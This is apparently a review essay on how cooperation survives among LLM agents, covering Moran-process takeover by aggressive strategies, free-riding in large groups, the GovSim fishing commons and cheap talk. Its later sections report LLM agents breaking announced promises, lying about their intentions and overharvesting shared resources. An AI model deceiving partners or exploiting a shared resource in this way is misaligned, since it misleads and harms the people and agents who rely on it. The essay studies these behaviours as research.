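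The outcome was worse when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive. With GPT-4o's plain strategies, aggression then took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly the 67% expected by chance, because the two types earned almost the same in total. Aggressive agents earned 1.81 points per round from each other, while cooperative agents earned only 1.55 from them, so aggression was the best response to aggression. Cooperative agents made up for this by earning about 3 from each other. Across its eleven partners, an aggressive agent earned 21.37 points per round and a cooperative agent earned 21.38.

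Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment in 2026 with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model was tested with three prompts, for twelve combinations in total. The experiment ran each starting population 500 times. In the conditions with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over.

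| Aggressive agents at the start | By chance alone | Lowest | Average of the twelve | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2% | 13% | 27% |
| 4 of 12, with errors | 33% | 14% | 29% | 40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12% | 42% | 65% |
| 8 of 12, with errors | 67% | 52% | 65% | 77% |

Without errors, aggression did worse than chance in every combination, even when it started with a two-thirds majority. From that majority, its rate ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plain prompt to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the scenario prompt.

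Errors raised the takeover rate in all twelve combinations from the even start. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors can hide aggression, because a victim can't be sure that a defection was deliberate and so hesitates to retaliate. The average takeover rates with errors were also close to what chance would produce, which suggests that errors mostly weaken selection against aggression without giving aggressive agents an advantage.

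With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the refinement prompt, for example, payoffs were so similar that selection could hardly favour either type. With errors, aggressive agents earned 1.95 from each other and 2.02 from cooperators, while cooperators earned 1.98 from aggressive agents and 2.05 from each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest exception among the newer models. When runs with errors began with an aggressive majority, its aggressive agents took over in 77% of them with the scenario prompt and 73% with the refinement prompt, so selection probably favoured them.

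### Why refinement helped aggressive agents

Asking a model to improve its strategies usually helped the aggressive ones most. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, refinement raised the aggressive takeover rate from 2% to 23% when the attitudes started in equal numbers, and from 12% to 59% when aggressive agents started with a majority.

The refined aggressive strategies did better because they cooperated more. Claude's plain aggressive strategies earned 1 point per round against each other, since both sides defected throughout. After refinement, they earned 2.43. Their payoff against cooperative strategies rose from 1.89 to 2.82, close to the 3 points that mutual cooperation brings. The difference in cooperation rate between Claude's cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

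This makes the higher takeover rate less alarming. A population of Claude's refined aggressive agents would earn 2.43 points per round, far more than a population of its plain ones. Zúñiga Bolívar reasonably warns that refinement may make aggressive outcomes more likely in deployed systems, but the refined agents that take over are also much less destructive. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the scenario prompt is more worrying because its aggressive agents spread readily and earned only 1.29 points per round from each other.

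GPT-5.4 Mini was a partial exception. With an even start, refinement raised its aggressive type's takeover rate only from 2% to 4%, while the cooperative type's rate rose from 53% to 70%. Its refined aggressive strategies still earned only 1.07 against each other.

Very aggressive strategies spread poorly for the same reason. GPT-5.4 Mini's plain aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, and when they started with a two-thirds majority, they took over in only 22% of runs. GPT-4o's plain aggressive strategies cooperated with each other about 30% of the time and took over in 66% of runs from the same starting majority. Agents that never cooperate lose the benefits of cooperating with their own kind, so the aggressive agents most likely to spread are those that defect selectively.

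### What a lone aggressor would do

Neither study included a single aggressive agent among cooperators, the case that matters most for invasion. The smallest aggressive group was four of the twelve agents. But the average payoffs Zúñiga Bolívar published for each pairing are enough to calculate how a lone aggressor would do in the same Moran process.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plain prompt, a lone aggressive agent among eleven cooperative ones would earn 1.89 points per round from each of them, while they would earn 2.98 from each other. The aggressive agent would take over about 0.2% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. With refined strategies, it would take over about 5% of the time. When four of the twelve agents start out aggressive, the same calculation gives takeover rates of 2% with the plain prompt and 23% with refined strategies, which matches the simulations. Without errors,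 a lone aggressive agent would not do better than chance in any of the twelve combinations.

These cooperative populations look fairly safe from a single aggressive newcomer. Their long matches help a lot, because gaining 2 points once by defecting first is trivial over 1,000 rounds. The same strategies might do much worse in matches of two or three rounds.

A more basic limitation is that every agent in a given population used strategies written by the same model. Claude's aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies competed only with each other, as did Gemini's. The experiments therefore show what happens when users of one model give it different instructions, but not whether Gemini's aggressive strategies could invade a population of Claude's cooperative ones. Claude's cooperative strategies might have weaknesses that its own aggressive strategies never exploit. Willis and colleagues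 later mixed models in their population of 512 users, but for group games instead of games between pairs.

### Four Chinese laboratories

The 2026 experiment also had each model turn its own written strategies into code. A model that wrote a good aggressive strategy but coded it badly would have looked less aggressive than it was. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, removed this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for four models from Chinese laboratories. The rest of the design stayed the same. These are the aggressive takeover rates with the plain prompt:

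| Model | Developer | 4 of 12 at the start | 8 of 12 at the start | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 2% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 8% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| By chance alone | | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The average in the first column is 5%, the same as for the four Western models with the plain prompt. The Western models ranged from 2% to 14%, so in both groups individual models differed much more than the group averages did. To check that GPT-5.4 Mini's coding hadn't skewed these results, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the strategies. No model's rate in the first column moved by more than 4 percentage points.

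The study describes Kimi and Qwen as resistant to aggressive takeover and GLM and DeepSeek as prone to it. That grouping fits the results for the plain prompt without errors. With errors, Qwen's plain strategies had the highest takeover rate of the four, at 77%, up from 19%. Its cooperative strategies may have forgiven too little, which does almost no harm until errors set off repeated retaliation. When aggressive agents started with a majority and errors occurred, only Kimi's stayed below the chance rate with all three prompts.

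The prompt also mattered a lot. When there were no errors, GLM's takeover rate from an aggressive majority was 45% with the plain prompt and 70% with the scenario prompt. A buyer who knew only which model an agent used would therefore know rather little about how easily aggression could spread among its copies.

### Is the developer a reliable guide?

Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded that each developer's models have a distinctive strategic "fingerprint". In their tournaments, OpenAI's models were trusting, Google's were ruthless when it benefited them, and Claude was the most forgiving. Zúñiga Bolívar likewise found that the developer was the best available predictor of whether aggression spread, but warned that Google's two models differed more from each other than some models from different developers did.

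These profiles did not carry over to newer models. Affonso measured GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in ordinary repeated games and, like Payne and Alloui-Cros, found the OpenAI model more cooperative (50% versus 29%). Among the newer models, Gemini 3 Flash was more cooperative than GPT-5 Mini (57% versus 6%). Anyone who chose OpenAI's small models in 2025 because they were cooperative would have been wrong to expect the same of their successors.

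The set-up of the game can affect how often a model cooperates as much as its developer does. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29% of the time in Affonso's games but 85% in the long matches of Payne and Alloui-Cros. GPT-4o mini's figures were 50% and 88%. Affonso's models usually knew which round would be the last, and they faced a different set of opponents, including some that always defected.

The contrast is even sharper for GPT-4o. In Willis and colleagues' Moran process, its cooperative and neutral strategies together took over in most runs from an even start. But in an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, summarised by Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation among GPT-4o agents fell over ten generations. The agents played a donor game, in which one agent can give up resources to benefit another. The best-performing half survived each generation, and newcomers wrote their strategies after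 getting advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but didn't rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that some of these changes came from how the models rewrote strategies rather than from selection.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Affonso counted how often a model cooperated, while the Moran experiments measured whether a model's aggressive strategies could outcompete its own cooperative ones. A low takeover rate might mean that a model writes robust cooperative strategies or that it writes poor aggressive ones, as GPT-5.4 Mini seems to. Such a model could still be easy for another developer's agents to exploit.

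Developers' updates also differ from the invasions in these models because an update can change a large share of the agents at once, whereas a classic invader starts rare. Suppose one developer supplies 60% of the agents in a market where everyone plays Tit for Tat, and an update turns them all into constant defectors. If partners meet ten times on average, defectors would need to make up about 94% of the population to spread, so the remaining reciprocators would still earn more. If partners meet only 2.5 times on average, the threshold is 50%, and cooperation would start to collapse immediately. A single defecting agent could not have caused that collapse in a large population.

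## Why can a few free-riders ruin a large group?

An agent with one partner can punish a defection by withholding cooperation. In a group that shares a common benefit, it usually can't punish the defector alone. If it retaliates by no longer limiting its use of a shared service, the service slows down for everyone, including agents that did nothing wrong. This makes it harder to punish a free-rider, an agent that takes a share of a common benefit without contributing to it.

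The standard model is the public goods game, which Li and Shirado's groups of four also played. In Willis and colleagues' version, each of n players has 1 point per round to keep or contribute, and the pot again doubles before everyone shares it equally. If c players contribute, a contributor earns 2c/n and a free-rider earns 2c/n + 1. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

In a group of four, a lone free-rider earns 2.5 points and the other three earn 1.5 each. In a group of 64, the free-rider earns 2.97 and the others earn 1.97 each. Its defection lowers each of their payoffs by only 0.03 points, compared with 0.5 in the smaller group, so they have less reason to react. Yet the free-rider gains 0.97 points by defecting, almost twice as much as in the smaller group.

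### One response for the whole group

Suppose the residents contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if enough of the others contributed in the previous round. If they tolerate even one defection, a lone free-rider in a group of 64 earns 2.97 points per round, while residents of groups without a free-rider earn 2, so free-riding spreads. If they tolerate none, everyone stops contributing after the first round, and the free-rider earns 2.97 once and then 1 per round. Over 20 rounds it earns about 22 points, while residents of groups without a free-rider earn 40.

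The same holds more generally. In their review of the theory, *When is bigger better?*, Powers and Lehmann (2016) report that when groups form at random, the only stable rule of this kind is to help if all the others helped. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) proves that this strict rule is neutrally stable, meaning that no rare newcomer does better than the residents, though one that does equally well can still spread by chance.

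Agents following the strict rule protect the population by giving up on any group that contains a free-rider. One free-rider in a group of 64 cuts the other members' earnings from 40 points to 21. The population can sustain such losses only if most groups contain no free-riders. If 1% of agents free-ride, a resident has a 97% chance of having no free-riders among its companions in a group of four, but only a 53% chance in a group of 64.

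We can work out the invasion threshold from this. Let x be the share of strict reciprocators, let everyone else always defect, and let each group play r rounds. By contributing in the first round, a reciprocator gives up 1 − 2/n points. It gains 1 point in each later round if all its companions are reciprocators too, which happens with probability x^(n−1). Reciprocators therefore earn more than free-riders if

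x^(n−1) > (1 − 2/n)/(r − 1).

With 20 rounds, the thresholds are:

| Group size | Free-rider's gain per round while others contribute | Loss to each other member | Free-riders spread above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 19% |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |

In every row, the threshold is about three free-riders per group on average. A large group is easier to ruin because three free-riders are a much smaller share of it. For comparison, Tit for Tat players who meet in pairs for ten rounds can survive until defectors exceed 94% of the population.

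A gentler response doesn't solve the problem in large groups. Under proportional Tit for Tat, an agent contributes with a probability equal to the share of its companions that contributed in the last round. In a group of four, one constant free-rider makes the others' contributions fall by a third each round, and the free-rider earns 24.5 points over 20 rounds. In a group of 64, contributions fall by only 1/63 per round, and the free-rider earns 54 points over the same 20 rounds, more than the 40 that residents earn elsewhere. Powers and Lehmann call this dilution, because the group's response to any one member shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to group size.

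Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, calculated how generous zero-determinant players can afford to be in a group. If s is the companions' loss from a breakdown in cooperation, divided by the generous player's own, a lone defector does better than the residents once

n > (2 − s)/(1 − s).

With s = 0.8, generous players can resist defectors in groups of up to six. To resist them in a group of 64, s must be above 0.98, which leaves almost no room for generosity. In simulations, generous strategies were the most common type in groups smaller than six, and selfish strategies did better in larger groups.

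### Errors in a large group

The strict rule also works badly when agents make mistakes, because strict reciprocators stop contributing for the rest of the game after one mistaken defection. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, a group of four has a 45% chance of getting through 20 rounds without an error, while a group of 64 has only a 53% chance of getting through a single round without one.

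Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, found a rule that restores cooperation after a mistake. An All-or-None player contributes only after a round in which everyone did the same thing, whether that was contributing or defecting. When everyone follows this rule, one mistake leads to a round in which everybody defects, and then everybody contributes again. With two players, this is Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Pinheiro and colleagues considered every rule that depends only on how many players contributed in the last round. With 5% errors and 25 rounds on average, populations spent most of their time near All-or-None.

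But they only looked at groups of two to ten, and contributors got back 85% of what they put in at every group size. In Willis and colleagues' game, that return falls from 50% in a group of four to 3% in a group of 64. If All-or-None players make no errors in that game, a constant free-rider in a group of n averages 2 − 1/n points per round against them, only 1/n less than they earn among themselves. With 1% errors and a very long game, All-or-None players in groups of four earn 1.95 and a lone free-rider earns 1.73. In groups of 64, All-or-None players earn 1.53 and the free-rider earns 1.68. The free-rider starts to earn more than the others at about fifteen members.

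### Hundreds of agents from three developers

Most of these calculations assume that all residents follow one simple rule. Willis and colleagues instead tested complete strategies that language models wrote in advance, as in their earlier study of pairs. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies with a collective or a selfish attitude. They used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective one, to avoid depending on a single word. This produced 512 strategies per model and attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in all. Every game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many of the others had cooperated.

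One of the games was the public goods game. In another, the Collective Risk game, everybody receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes 1 point each, and members who contributed nothing also keep the point they started with. In a third, the Common Pool game, members harvest a stock that regrows, and those who harvest intensively take twice as much as those who show restraint. The stock stays full if everybody shows restraint, but disappears for good if everybody harvests intensively in the same round.

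Willis and colleagues first had each model's strategies play among themselves in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested every possible mix of attitudes, drawing 200 random groups for each mix, and scored each group's total payoff from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collapses at about 60% selfish | Stays fairly high even if all are selfish | Collapses at about 60% selfish, almost to the minimum |
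| Collective Risk | High up to about 60% selfish | High up to about 50% selfish | High up to about 55% selfish |
| Common Pool | High if all are collective; worsens with group size under a selfish majority | Good for any mix in groups of 4; only 50% in groups of 64 even if all are collective | High if all are collective; worsens with group size under a selfish majority |

A few selfish agents did not ruin these groups directly, because the collective strategies were mostly too tolerant. Willis and colleagues published the most typical public goods strategy for each model and attitude. GPT's collective strategy contributes as long as at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Claude's always contributes if half of the others did, and sometimes if fewer did. Gemini's also has a threshold of about half. If the group falls short, it stops contributing, then has a 50% chance of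 resuming in each round.

With strategies like these, a group of 64 keeps contributing even if 20 members never do. This tolerance limits the immediate damage but means free-riding can spread. A lone constant free-rider among 63 such agents would collect 59 points over 20 rounds, while each agent in a group with no free-riders would collect 40, so a user who compared results would want the free-rider's set-up.

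### What happens when users copy each other

In the next experiment, Willis and colleagues mixed all three models in their population of 512 users. In each generation, every agent played in at least four randomly formed groups, and users then had a chance to copy a more successful set-up. A user's model and attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations.

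| | Public goods | Collective Risk | Common Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare score, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare score, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In groups of 64, the selfish attitude dominated all three games. Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini reached 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in Collective Risk. In the Common Pool game, selfish Claude had 38% and selfish GPT had 29%.

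The 23% for Collective Risk is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. The worst outcome in that game is for the group to fall one contributor short of the number it needs, because all their contributions are then wasted.

Collective Risk is especially hard in large groups because a contribution matters only if it tips the group over the threshold, which is less likely when there are more members. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* also discusses this link between group size and influence. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets 2 back if the contribution is decisive, so contributing is worthwhile only if that happens more than half the time. If the other members contribute independently at random, the chance of being decisive is at most 44% in a group of four and at most about 10% in a group of 64. Agents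 could do better if a fixed half of the group always contributed, but anonymous agents that can't talk have no obvious way to decide which half.

### Does group selection explain the small groups?

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection sustained cooperation in groups of four playing the public goods and Common Pool games. By chance, some small groups contain only collective agents. If these groups do very well, the collective attitude can spread even though collective agents usually do worse than selfish ones in mixed groups.

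In the public goods game, this can't protect agents that contribute unconditionally. When groups form at random, a free-rider is just as likely as a contributor to be grouped with three contributors, and both receive the same amount on average from the other members. But the contributor also puts in 1 point and gets only half a point of it back, so it earns half a point less than a free-rider on average, whatever the mix of the population.

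Biologists call this strong altruism, because the contributor would be better off in absolute terms if it kept its point. According to *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, strong altruism can't evolve in randomly formed groups. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* likewise says that it requires altruists to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Weak altruism, in which the contributor gains but its companions gain more, can evolve in random groups. When the pot only doubles, contributing is not weak altruism in any group of three or more players.

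In groups of four, unconditional contributors would earn half a point less than free-riders, a quarter of the range of possible payoffs. In the simulation, a contributor would then copy a free-rider about 56% of the time, and a free-rider would copy a contributor 44% of the time. With random switching at 0.25%, we estimate that contributors would settle at about 2% of the population. Collective users actually made up 40%, so their strategies must have done something that unconditional contribution doesn't.

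In the public goods game, the welfare score equals the share of moves that are contributions. In groups of four, agents contributed in 65% of their moves, although only 40% of users had a collective agent. Selfish agents must have contributed in at least 40% of their moves. In groups of 64, 11% of users had a collective agent but only 4% of moves were contributions, which suggests that most collective agents had stopped contributing most of the time. This helps explain why they didn't disappear, because an agent that has stopped contributing loses almost nothing to free-riders.

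Both attitudes thus produced mostly conditional strategies, and these work better in small groups. If two members of a group of four defect, contributions fall by half, which is enough to make many collective strategies stop contributing. In a group of 64, the same effect takes about 32 defectors, and a single agent's choice rarely changes what the others do.

Willis and colleagues checked their explanation by raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out the luck of landing in a good group. If lucky groups kept cooperation alive, it should have declined. In groups of four, the collective share stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the Common Pool game. But I would not treat this as a decisive test, because selection was so weak that copying depended almost entirely on average payoffs, so luck would have made little difference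 under either explanation.

Selection strength mattered more. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times stronger, the collective share in groups of four fell from 40% to 18% in the public goods game, but agents still contributed in 49% of their moves. Much of the remaining cooperation must have come from selfish agents that contributed conditionally. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, similarly found that conditional strategies kept cooperation stable even under strong selection within groups, in a model where groups also compete with each other. The most successful strategy could contribute fully without being open to exploitation. The general case is less settled, since Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue from models and an experiment that neither repeated interaction nor competition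 between groups reliably supports cooperation.

A simpler explanation for the Common Pool result is that, in groups of four, the game is not a true social dilemma. Suppose each member either always shows restraint or always harvests intensively. If all four show restraint, each collects 40 units over 20 rounds. If one harvests intensively, it collects 46 and the others collect 23 each. Those three still do better by holding back, because if one of them also harvested intensively, the stock would collapse much faster and that member's total would drop from 23 to 12.

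In a large population that forms groups of four at random, constant over-users would therefore level off at about 16%, even if everyone else always showed restraint. In a group of 64, a lone over-user collects 79 units instead of 40 and barely affects the stock, so over-users can keep spreading until the damage is severe.

### One greedy agent at a shared lake

In these games, a defector can do only a fixed amount of harm. An agent that can take as much as it likes is more dangerous. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that allows this. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each, indefinitely. They choose their catches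 in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested ran out of fish within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs across the lake and two equivalent settings. Poor foresight was part of the problem, since reminding the models how much the group could take without shrinking the stock added four months to survival on average.

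Piatti and colleagues then tested how well GPT-4o's cooperative norms would survive a greedy newcomer. Four agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing the resource before a fifth joined. It was told to maximise its own profit and knew nothing of what had happened before. Average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6, and the average catch from 66 tons to 35. Runs lasting all 12 months fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer overfished at first but cut its catch after the others objected.

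*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used GovSim to test groups of four agents in which one was uncooperative from the start. It tested six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including open greed, deception and threats. The table shows the average number of rounds the resource lasted across all six, out of a maximum of 12.

| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
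|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Open greed was among the most destructive behaviours. The least destructive agent was one that overfished only after somebody else had.

Each of the four agents can safely take 12.5 tons a month. If one takes 25 and the others don't react, the group takes 62.5 tons. The stock falls from 100 tons to 75 after one month and to 25 after two, and the lake is empty in the third. The other three could save it by cutting their catches to about 8 tons each, but the greedy agent would then earn three times as much as each of them.

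However, an agent that ruins its group won't necessarily spread through a population. Members of the cooperative GPT-5-mini groups caught 120 units each on average. With an uncooperative agent present, the average fell to 55. Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't report the uncooperative agent's catch, but we can estimate it roughly from their measure of inequality. If the other three agents caught equal amounts, they took about 40 units each and the uncooperative agent took about 45% of the total, or roughly 100 units, which is less than the average in a cooperative group.

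On that estimate, the intruder did far better than its companions but worse than agents in groups without an intruder. Users who could compare many separate groups would have no reason to copy it. But if users see only their own lake, or if everybody depends on the same lake or online service, they have no better-run group to compare with, and the greedy agent looks like the best choice until the resource is gone.

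A shared resource can also collapse without any newcomer. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model share an energy reserve that refilled over time. Each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity supply going and couldn't communicate with the others. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet their demand. When demand was 10% or 20% above the maximum refill rate, all three overdrew it, although the researchers calculated that the agents could have sustained it and done better in the long run. Under such scarcity, an operator who blamed a collapse on a newcomer might be wrong.

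### When size does less harm

In experiments with people, larger groups sometimes cooperate more than smaller ones. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a public goods game and less in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. They also cite an analysis of 27 earlier public goods experiments, which found a moderate positive effect of group size.

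How many free-riders a large group can withstand depends on whether a contribution becomes more valuable as the group grows. When the pot only doubles, each member's share of a contribution shrinks with every new member. If every contribution instead gives each member half a point, regardless of group size, full cooperation in a group of 64 earns everyone 32 points per round instead of 2. With strict reciprocators and 20 rounds, free-riders would then need to exceed about 11% of the population to spread, compared with 5% when the pot doubles. A service with fixed capacity resembles the doubled pot, while information that any number of agents can read without using it up is closer to the half-point case. Even in the half-point case, the threshold is far below the 70% for groups of four.

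Stable neighbourhoods can also help cooperation survive. In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2011), agents on a grid play only in groups with their neighbours, and large groups can tolerate a small number of defectors. Wang and Su (2026) show in *Public goods games on any population structure* that public goods games can support cooperation on almost any fixed network when selection is weak. Neither result applies to a population like Willis and colleagues', in which strangers form new groups at random.

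Another way to protect a large group is to let its members withhold cooperation from individual free-riders. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) arranged groups of about 39 people in rings. After each round of a public goods game, everyone played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their two nearest neighbours. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the common pot, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. Agents that share a service could do the same if they also dealt with each other in pairs and could see who was overusing it. The anonymous assistants in Willis and colleagues' example can do neither. Messages might help a group single out a free-rider, and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) examines groups with one invader among three residents. Fines or exclusion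 would let the group act against the free-rider alone.

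## Does talking, or reading each other's code, protect cooperators?

Language models can talk to each other, unlike the classic strategies. An agent can promise to cooperate, explain that a defection was a mistake or complain about a free-rider. It could also let its partners read the code that chooses its moves. Either might help cooperators recognise each other, but exploiters can make promises and publish code too.

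### When is a promise worth believing?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses no points by sending it and isn't bound by it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a message shouldn't change what the partner does. An agent that intends to cooperate gains 3 points if its partner cooperates too, because it gets 3 instead of 0. An agent that intends to defect gains 4, because it gets 5 instead of 1. If promises worked, both agents would promise to cooperate, so the partner learns nothing from a promise. The partner's own best move is to defect anyway. A contract could change this by penalizing broken promises.

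Cheap talk can work when interests overlap, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. A player that volunteers gets 0. The others get 1 each if somebody volunteers, and everyone loses 5 if nobody does. If one player announces that it will volunteer and the others believe it and stay out, that player would lose 5 points by breaking its promise. A player that didn't intend to volunteer would have no reason to say it would, since that would only discourage the others from volunteering. The others can therefore believe the promise without any enforcement.

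The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma falls somewhere in between. Two Tit for Tat players who keep retaliating after a mistake would both gain from returning to cooperation, so an apology could help them. But a constant defector would also have reason to send the same apology and then defect again.

### Do language models keep their promises?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models on six one-round games. They gave each model an announcement it had supposedly made, told it what the others had announced, and let it choose. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The researchers wrote the promises, and breaking one sometimes hurt nobody, so this figure isn't a rate of betrayal. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. In most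 cases, the model's written reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

In Shi and colleagues' study with the Diner's Dilemma, each agent wrote a private plan before making its own announcement, so the researchers could see whether it planned to break its word. GPT-5.2 agents playing together broke 96.7% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, nearly always as planned. They broke only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke none in that game. This fits the theory, since the players' interests overlap much more there.

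Broken announcements don't always do harm, though. In the Diner's Dilemma, five Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4% of theirs by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one.

Honest announcements don't guarantee cooperation either. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, about 90% of their first announcements were false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced that they would order the expensive one. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2, the amount each player gets when everyone defects. A platform that scored agents only on whether they did what they announced would rate these agents highly.

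Models may also misstate their intentions when nobody has suggested lying. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game declared what they would do next turn, and 44% of the declarations were false. Explicit permission to lie raised the share to 65%. Some were threats the agents never carried out, so not every false declaration was an attempt to exploit someone.

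### Messages between two partners

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* directly tested whether messages help cooperators resist invasion. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B and differed only in a line of their prompt. Neutral agents got no extra instruction. Benevolent agents were told to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive, but to defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told to put themselves first and that they could consider misleading the opponent.

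Each game lasted 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, and every move had a 10% chance of flipping. The researchers, however, told the agents that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round. Every pairing played 15 games without messages and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence per round, which its partner read before the next move.

Messages helped honest agents recover from mistakes. In one game without messages, two neutral agents retaliated at different times after a defection and ended up defecting for good. In a game with messages, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated in the next round. Across all games, messages raised neutral agents' chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

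Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents broke 1.1%, and benevolent agents broke none. The researchers also measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next move, where one bit is enough to tell which of two equally likely moves the sender will make. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried about half a bit, while those from deceptive agents carried 0.02 bits, close to the zero that theory predicts when interests conflict. Partners could see each broken promise in the next round, so the deception mostly led to mutual defection.

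To find out which type would spread, the researchers put the average payoffs per round into the replicator equation:

| | Neutral partner | Deceptive partner | Benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent earns | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive agent earns | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent agent earns | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The study doesn't label this table as the one with messages, but its pattern matches that condition. Each column shows what the three types earn when nearly all partners are of one type:

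- **Neutral residents** earn 2.33 from each other. A deceptive newcomer earns only 1.69, but a benevolent one earns 2.34 and can invade.
- **Deceptive residents** earn 1.45 from each other. Neutral and benevolent newcomers both earn more, so either can invade.
- **Benevolent residents** earn 1.90 from each other. A neutral newcomer earns 1.84 and a deceptive one 1.63, so neither can invade.

Only the benevolent type is stable in this table. To test how much this result depended on chance, the researchers resampled their games 2,000 times and recalculated the payoffs. With messages, the benevolent type was stable in 70% of the resampled tables. Without messages, it was stable in 21%, the neutral type in 86% and the deceptive type in 26%. The last three figures add up to more than 100% because a table can have more than one stable type.

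Benevolent agents can invade a neutral population, but only by scoring 2.34 points per round against 2.33. Over 15 games of 30 rounds, that lead comes to 4.5 points, less than an agent gets for one successful defection, so a single different move could have made the neutral type stable too. The benevolent type resists neutral newcomers by 0.06 points per round, or 27 points over the same number of rounds. Deceivers fall short by much more, 0.64 points per round against neutral residents and 0.27 against benevolent ones. The evidence that deceivers lose in pairs is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which honest type wins.

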